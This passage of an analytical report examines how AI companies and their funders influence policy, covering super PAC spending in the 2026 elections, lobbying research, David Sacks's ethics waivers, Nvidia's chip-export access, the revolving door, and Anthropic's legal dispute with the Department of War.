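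Public First was set up to oppose Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Yet Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC supporting a congressional candidate. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, or if the restriction covered only the second payment, which arrived after that candidate's primary. Even a strict restriction has a limited effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for research and lobbying, leaving the nonprofit more of its other donors'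 money to spend on elections.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First. In June 2026 he came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

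Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but probably not because of that spending. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. More than twice as much AI money was also spent for Bores as against him. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and in his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would take his cues from neither.

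Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work for Google, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a message to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that they will become targets if they lead a push for regulation without the industry, while Public First promises to support them if they do. Such a message could work even if it never changed an election result, because the thought of $8 million of hostile advertising in her district could be enough to deter a legislator from sponsoring an AI bill.

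But she may also notice that Bores became nationally known and attracted $19 million. He told the news site Pluribus News that the race had shown that AI was at the forefront of politics, according to the Arizona Capitol Times. To show that the warning worked, researchers would need to find bills that legislators dropped or weakened after June for fear of the super PACs. So far there is no good public evidence either way.

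### The results in November

The super PAC Leading the Future had won 25 of 28 primaries, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. A super PAC's record depends mostly on which candidates it picks. If it backed 28 candidates who each already had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect about 25 wins without changing any votes. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, describes crypto groups giving modest sums to near-certain winners to gain their goodwill and improve the groups' own records.

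Competitive races are a better test, but Sledge found in late October that the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest effort in such a race was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate, by Stan's count. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

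In North Carolina's first district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stricter AI rules, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) describes an advertisement that attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight counted 136 races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It is an advocacy group with an interest in the message, but a campaign that pays to attack its opponent's donors must at least believe that voters dislike those donors.

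Public First's record was mixed as well. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary supporting a Republican who won the primary but lost the general election. White points out that the Colorado result pleased only one part of the AI industry.

AI policy alone is unlikely to have decided many of these results. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. They found that persuasion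 was more likely to work in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. AI groups therefore had some reason to concentrate on primaries, which they did.

By October some donors seemed to have doubts. Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman reportedly cancelled a further $25 million for Leading the Future. The network still had more than $20 million after the election, at least twice what it had spent against Bores.

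### What lobbying buys

Economists struggle to measure the effect of lobbying because companies lobby most when they have most to gain. A company that lobbies for a tax break and gets it might have got it without lobbying.

Karam Kang, in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), studied all the energy bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008. She used a mathematical model of companies lobbying for and against each proposal to separate the effect of their spending from the proposal's chances without it. The spending had a very small effect on a proposal's chance of becoming law, but the average return was over 130% because the proposals were worth so much. For example, if a law would be worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point, the company gains $2.5 million on average, even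 though the lobbying changes the outcome only once in 200 cases.

Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz report a much larger figure in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), a study of a tax holiday that Congress gave multinational companies in 2004. Companies that had lobbied for the holiday saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying. But this figure assumes that the holiday depended on the lobbying, and companies that hadn't lobbied could use it too.

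Money may do more to stop laws than to pass them. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the better-funded side often didn't win. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed at all after four years. This favors whoever prefers existing law, so AI companies have an easier time opposing federal regulation than getting Congress to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill, even though much of the industry had supported the idea.

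Annual budgets can mislead for the same reason. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that recent national policy has matched the interests of the biggest spenders, and gives Nvidia as an example. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from about $640,000 to $4.9 million, and the government later relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The budget is evidence that Nvidia tried to influence policy, but it can't show that the spending had an effect, especially since Nvidia's chief executive was also talking to the president in person.

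### Whether regulators are captured

Regulatory capture means that regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. A company getting an amendment it wanted isn't enough to prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. There is good evidence that companies caused the August amendments to SB 1047, but the bill's supporters disagreed about whether those amendments made it worse.

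*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, reports what 17 AI policy experts said about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen raised agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen raised advocacy such as lobbying, ten raised the influence of industry money on academics, and nine raised the control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's high status among officials, and seven mentioned its influence on the media. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

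These counts record what 17 experts worry about. They don't measure how often capture happens, and so small a group can't represent everyone who works on AI policy. But the counts suggest that anyone who studies only bills and votes will miss agenda-setting, the stage that concerns these experts most, because a proposal that never reaches the agenda leaves no amended text to compare.

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory examined the European committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow such standards can be presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes them decides much of what the law requires in practice. Of the committee's 143 members, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. These figures are good evidence that industry had the opportunity to influence the standards, but they don't show whether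 the standards are weaker as a result.

In the newspaper column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that "capture" is too kind a word because the large AI companies are creating the regulations in the first place. James Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". This suspicion fits rules that cost a start-up as much as a large company, but it fits SB 1047 and the RAISE Act less well, since both exempted small developers. A large company could still gain from these two bills if it already did what they required and its large rivals did not.

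### Expertise and opposing lobbyists

Legislators also need to hear from companies. Few people outside the leading developers know how long a safety test takes or what a training run costs, and a law written without that knowledge could require something impossible. Some of what companies told California about SB 1047 was surely useful. But a legislator who lacks this knowledge often can't tell useful information from a self-serving claim. A public letter like Anthropic's is better in this respect than a private meeting, because opponents can read it and respond.

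The industry is divided too. Anthropic lobbies for limits on exporting chips that Nvidia wants to sell. Safety groups also have money, including from donors who pay for policy staff in government. By late June 2026, groups that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups that opposed it $22 million, according to figures in Rogelberg's article. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore wrong about elections when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The safety side's funders deserve the same scrutiny as Leading the Future's, and one of the largest is an AI company that the resulting laws would regulate.

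Rival lobbyists can correct each other's claims and make it harder for one company to write the rules alone. As with rival suppliers, the competition helps only where they disagree. Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state laws, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some of them too. State legislators would lose power under either plan, and they have no super PAC of comparable size to defend that power.

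## Advisers, appointees and personal access to officials

Lobbying reports cover only some of the people who influence officials. Under American law, an employee counts as a company's lobbyist only if he spends at least a fifth of his working time for the company on lobbying. A chief executive who calls the president once a month therefore doesn't have to register. An investor who takes a part-time job in the White House doesn't have to either, and neither does a foundation that pays a congressional aide's salary. Some of these people bring expertise that governments lack, but they may also have a stake in the outcome, which the public often learns about late, if at all.

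### Part-time officials who keep their investments

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that the government could temporarily hire experts who wouldn't give up their careers. These employees work, or expect to work, for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Most ethics rules apply to them, though sometimes less strictly, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006). A private firm can keep paying them while they serve.

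An official, even a part-time one, commits a crime by working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. To avoid this, they can sell the investment that creates the conflict, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. The official who appointed them can grant a waiver only after finding the investment too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity in the job. Waivers are common enough that the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure in the U.S. Government* includes a count of them by agency.

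The waivers for David Sacks attracted more attention than most, because he advised the president on two industries in which he was a large investor. Donald Trump named Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that the White House had scaled back the role because Sacks did not want to leave Craft or become a full-time official.

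Weiss (2025) reported that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own. In March 2025 the White House gave Sacks a waiver for his remaining holdings. The waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the crypto industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In ethics law, that phrase means rules for a whole industry, not a contract or an investigation that involves one company.

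The White House reasoned that private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of Sacks's investment assets. This way of measuring a conflict favours the rich. On the same reasoning, someone with $1 million could keep $38,000 of crypto, and someone with $1 billion could keep $38 million. A billionaire may care less about any given sum, but $38 million is a lot of money to anyone. Warren also complained that Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential, so outsiders couldn't check the percentage.

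A memo on Sacks's AI investments followed in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that he was apparently selling his stakes in developers of leading models and in the largest computing companies, such as xAI and Meta. He kept much of the rest. Public documents showed that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that one was Replit, which makes AI tools for programmers.

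According to Fortune (2025), The New York Times examined these holdings in November 2025 and concluded that Sacks had "positioned himself to personally benefit" from his government job. The disagreement was partly about what counts as an AI investment. The Times found that his filings listed hundreds of companies as hardware or software businesses, although those companies advertised themselves as AI companies.

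Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks denied any conflict. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers.

The first part of his defence is good. He did sell the investments most exposed to federal AI policy, which someone who took the job mainly to get rich would have had reason to keep. His point about the ethics office is weaker. According to the crypto waiver, the White House consulted the office but made the decision itself, and Trump had dismissed the office's director a month earlier. Dozens of technology executives praised Sacks after the Times article, but many of them stood to gain from his policies.

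### Whether the holdings changed the advice

In December 2025 Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. Sacks had recommended the idea several times before, and the White House had shelved it each time, according to Michigan Public. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had also spent months lobbying for it. Sacks clearly tried to get the order signed, and his efforts very probably contributed.

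Influencing policy was Sacks's job. The ethics question is whether he would have given different advice without the investments, and nobody has produced evidence that he would. Many people with no money in AI also oppose having fifty sets of state rules. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who campaigned against the order, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", not the conflicts. A decision in which Sacks's stated principles conflicted with Craft's investments would provide better evidence.

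Outsiders can almost never prove that money changed an official's mind, so the law bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, whatever their motives. A broad waiver removes that protection and leaves the public to rely on the official's character.

Sacks's status also depended on how many days he worked. In September 2025 eight members of Congress asked him for a count in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the annual limit of 130 days on July 25. Craft said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it. That is possible but leaves little room, because the limit averages two and a half days a week and any day with more than trivial government work counts, so a single evening call from California about chip policy could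 use up a day.

### Sacks after the White House

Sacks left the adviser's job on March 26, 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) as co-chair. The council can only make recommendations, but it covers a wider range of technology than his old job did.

*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) shows that almost all of the first 13 members of President Trump's second-term Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) were current or former chief executives. The members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Lisa Su of AMD, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen. Only one is a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and two were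 chief executives. Earlier presidents' councils had a similar mix. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were not on the new list, as Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*.

A seat on the council gives members a chance to influence policy, though several already had other ways to do so. Formal titles have been a poor guide to who runs AI policy in this White House. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, spent eight months directing the work of the departments and agencies involved.

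Sacks has also kept a public role. In September 2026 he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft. Craft replied that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group at its launch, and it has repeated his arguments against a coordinated slowdown of AI. It may be acting on his instructions, or its directors may simply agree with him.

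### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia's chief executive has had more access to Trump than almost anyone else in the industry, and the US government has changed its rules on selling Nvidia's chips to China several times. The dates of his meetings with Trump and of the rule changes are public, mostly from press reports and Nvidia's announcements.

| 2025 | Huang's contact or request | US decision |
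| --- | --- | --- |
| April | Attends a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club | April 9: Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China |
| July | Meets Trump on July 10 | July 14: Nvidia announces that the government has promised licences |
| August | Meets Trump on August 6 | August 8: the first licences, with 15% of revenue to go to the government |
| October | Argues for selling a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chips | Trump doesn't raise it with China's president on October 30 and later rules it out |
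| December | Meets Trump on December 3 | December 8: Trump allows sales of the H200, for a 25% share |

Policy changed within five days of meetings with Huang in July, August and December, but the events of April suggest that such meetings do not reliably produce a change. Nvidia had designed the H20 to be weak enough for export under the older rules, but the administration had been planning to restrict it anyway. NPR reported on April 9 that officials had dropped the plan after the dinner, where seats cost $1 million. According to a securities filing by Nvidia, the government told the company that same day that it would need a licence. Five days later, Nvidia announced up to $500 billion of production in the United States, and the government told it that the restriction would last indefinitely.

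Meetings and decisions may also fall close together because of how they are scheduled. A president is more likely to see a chief executive when a decision about the executive's company is already due, and officials may delay announcing it until the visit.

The changes have good explanations apart from Huang. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the July decision on the H20 to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. The decision on the H200 came less than six weeks after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a wider truce. The government also wanted a share of the revenue. Some officials, including Sacks, believed that Chinese companies would develop better chips of their own if they couldn't buy American ones. In September 2025 Sacks urged senators to drop a provision that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, according to Mintz's *White House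 Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December. By then Nvidia was also spending much more on lobbying.

Even so, Huang probably had an effect. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that he had argued the case to Trump in person, with Sacks as an ally. Trump gave a more specific account of the August deal, telling reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%, a difference worth $50 million to Nvidia on each $1 billion of sales. Trump had little reason to invent a concession, though he enjoys telling stories about haggling and the government didn't promptly turn the 15% into a regulation.

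The events of October also suggest the limits of such access. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump's senior advisers, including Lutnick and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, opposed the sale of Blackwell chips. Huang seems to have succeeded when some of the president's advisers already agreed with him and the chip wasn't Nvidia's best. To show that Huang was necessary to the outcome, a historian would need to know what officials advised Trump before and after each meeting.

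### The funders of AI safety

Opponents of regulation make similar accusations about the money behind its supporters. Much of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so he had a financial interest in AI policy as well as a philanthropic one.

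In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, not much less than Musk's $38 million. Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy wrote publicly that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because the partnership gave it a chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

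Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI openly bought access. Disclosing the conflict of interest let readers judge it but didn't remove it. Nobody has published evidence that Karnofsky's vote determined any board decision. He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and later voted to dismiss Altman. Linking the grant to the dismissal would require evidence that Open Philanthropy chose her for the board or told her what to do, and in her own testimony she gives other reasons for her vote.

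Open Philanthropy also gave early funding to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work on technology policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working in several of the offices most involved in AI law. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some also argued that the licensing rules popular in these circles would help established companies, including Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent of it. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work.

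The reply answers only the claim that a funder gives the fellows orders. A funder can also influence an office by choosing whom to train. If 20 applicants know the subject equally well and the five who worry most about catastrophe get the places, the offices will hear more about catastrophe, even if every fellow is sincere. To test for this, researchers would have to compare fellows with rejected applicants, or bills from offices that hosted a fellow with bills from similar offices that did not.

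Outside funders have placed staff in government for decades. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and in 2023 it placed a group of AI fellows with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. In 2022 Politico reported that a foundation of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had indirectly paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office, and that the office's own lawyer had raised ethical concerns. Schmidt was a large investor in AI at the time. Any objection to Horizon's fellows based on who pays them would also apply to these placements.

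The evidence of an effect is stronger for RAND, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. According to Politico, RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND responded that its purpose is to share its research with policymakers. Officials had asked for its help and some were already worried about the same dangers, so they might have written a similar rule anyway. Trump revoked the order 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

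### The revolving door

People also move between companies and the agencies that oversee them. Michael Kratsios, Sacks's co-chair on PCAST, worked for the AI company Scale AI before he took over the White House science office. Elizabeth Kelly, the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, and former British finance minister George Osborne joined OpenAI. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, went to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

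American law restricts what former officials may do more than where they may work. They may not represent a private client on matters they handled in office, and senior officials must wait through a cooling-off period before contacting their old colleagues on a client's behalf, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. A former official can usually still tell a new employer whom to call and what to say. The one-year cooling-off period for senior staff doesn't apply to a special government employee who served fewer than 60 days in the previous year, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*.

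In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue on average after that senator left office. The lobbyists' expertise hadn't changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access, though this doesn't show that the access changed any laws.

The prospect of a job in industry doesn't always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and three colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), found that lawyers at America's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later joined firms defending companies against it had generally been tougher while in office. They may have been showing future employers how good they were. An AI safety institute may be different, because its staff write advice and test models more than they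 fight cases, and an AI company might prefer to hire someone it had found easy to work with.

In Britain, ministers replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business. The government announced his appointment on January 21, 2025, the same day that Microsoft and OpenAI announced looser compute terms. Six weeks later the CMA closed its inquiry into the two companies, giving particular weight to those terms. The timing alone can't show whether the appointment or the new terms led to the closure.

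Other facts make it less likely that Gurr was the cause. CMA officials, not the chair, decide whether a merger case should go past the first stage. Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud computing, so loyalty to Amazon, his former employer, would have given him a reason to want a tougher outcome for Microsoft. In July 2025, while Gurr was chair, an independent CMA group recommended that the authority consider special regulation of both companies' cloud businesses.

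His appointment could still have added to the pressure on the CMA to promote growth. An internal draft that became milder after January 21 for no legal or factual reason would be evidence that it had an effect, but no such draft is public.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 Trump promised an "AI Force" and called the fear of a superintelligence threatening humanity a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). On October 4 he announced it as the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*) and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due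 around February 1, 2027.

Trump said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This is a broader group than PCAST's members, but consultation can range from meeting officials every week to sending them letters that go unread.

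Clayton is a full-time official, so he can't rely on the lighter rules that Sacks had. He came to government in 2025 from the board of Apollo, an investment firm that finances data centres. As with Sacks, Karnofsky and Gurr, that background is a reason to check his remaining interests, but it doesn't prove anything about his advice. Once the report is out, readers can compare its recommendations with what each group asked for, if the task force publishes the requests.

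## Governments as customers, investors and sources of pressure

The officials whom AI companies lobby can also pressure those companies without passing a law. A government can end a contract, withhold an export licence, criticise a company in public or buy its shares. State attorneys general obtained conditions on OpenAI's restructuring because they could object to it. The best-documented case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic sued, and the department had to give the court its internal records.

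### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Their terms were looser than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the terms still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

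In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled surveillance on a scale that existing law didn't address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

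On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

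Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The designation had relied on a memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

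### The government's case and the company's

The government argued that a private company should have no say in lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander can't reasonably wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Government lawyers added that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to reflect its own moral views.

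Anthropic replied that the limits had applied for two years, during which the department had given it a top-secret clearance and never raised a supply chain concern. The company can't change a model or shut it down after delivery, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

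The concern about operational control is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which everyone agreed the department could do. The designation required evidence of possible sabotage, and that evidence was weak. In mid-March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim from his second declaration, and the government's lawyers eventually said that access to models already in use wasn't the department's real concern.

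### Two courts, two answers

The department had based its designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The older law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers more broadly to "any person". Companies must challenge exclusions under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
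| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | District court, San Francisco | Suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the older law |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| August 27 | District court, San Francisco | Finds the ban, the boycott and the designation under the older law unlawful |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

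In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves, including Michael's statement in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not require the department to use Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

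Lin's finding on motive is probably right, but Hegseth might have carried out his threat even if Amodei had refused in private. He had made it two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract. Lin answered that newspapers had already been covering the dispute, and that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk before they did.

The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Neomi Rao, one of the two judges in the majority, had called the technology a "fundamental black box". The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The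 black-box worry is reasonable, but it can't explain why the department singled out Anthropic, because the government conceded in the other case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the two latest rulings, the department can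 keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Anthropic can still sell to other agencies and to those contractors for other purposes.

### What the dispute changed at Anthropic

Anthropic kept both limits. After Hegseth's announcement, it said in a statement that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The department had its clearest effect on the company's policy earlier, when Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions through ordinary bargaining.

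On February 24, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also published its weaker policy on training more capable models. That policy doesn't cover military uses, though, and nobody has produced evidence that the department asked for the change.

The lost contract was small, worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and at that rate the contract would have brought in about 0.15% of annual revenue. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was far more serious. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that, within days, more than a hundred companies had contacted it with worries and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. The company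 estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) tried to reassure customers that the designation covered only their direct use of Claude in contracts with the department. The government's lawyer later agreed that Hegseth's wider boycott had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and answered "I don't know" when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it.

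The government pointed out that Anthropic had since become more valuable and continued to speak freely. Lin attributed this to her injunction, but strong demand for Claude must also have helped. According to Fortune (2026), the department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about its relations with the government. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts that risk in its headline. A company that sells shares to the public has to warn of anything that could seriously hurt it, so readers can infer little from the warning about how likely the harm is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the filing undersells the company, which risked a great deal of business in this dispute to keep two limits.

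### Gulf money

A state fund with no vote in a company can still influence it if the company hopes for more of the fund's money. Amodei described this risk in a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, which WIRED obtained. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators". He wasn't pleased about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to keep up with its rivals without access to that money.

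Amodei considered a purely financial stake much safer than building huge data centres in the Gulf, which Anthropic had opposed because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain. But he expected that investors might later ask for more than a return, and that the prospect of their investing in future rounds would give them some "soft power". He planned to see how much they would invest without conditions, and to refuse if they asked for any.

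The message is unusually good evidence that the investors have an opportunity for influence, because the person they might influence described that opportunity to his own staff. It doesn't show that any fund has tried to influence him.

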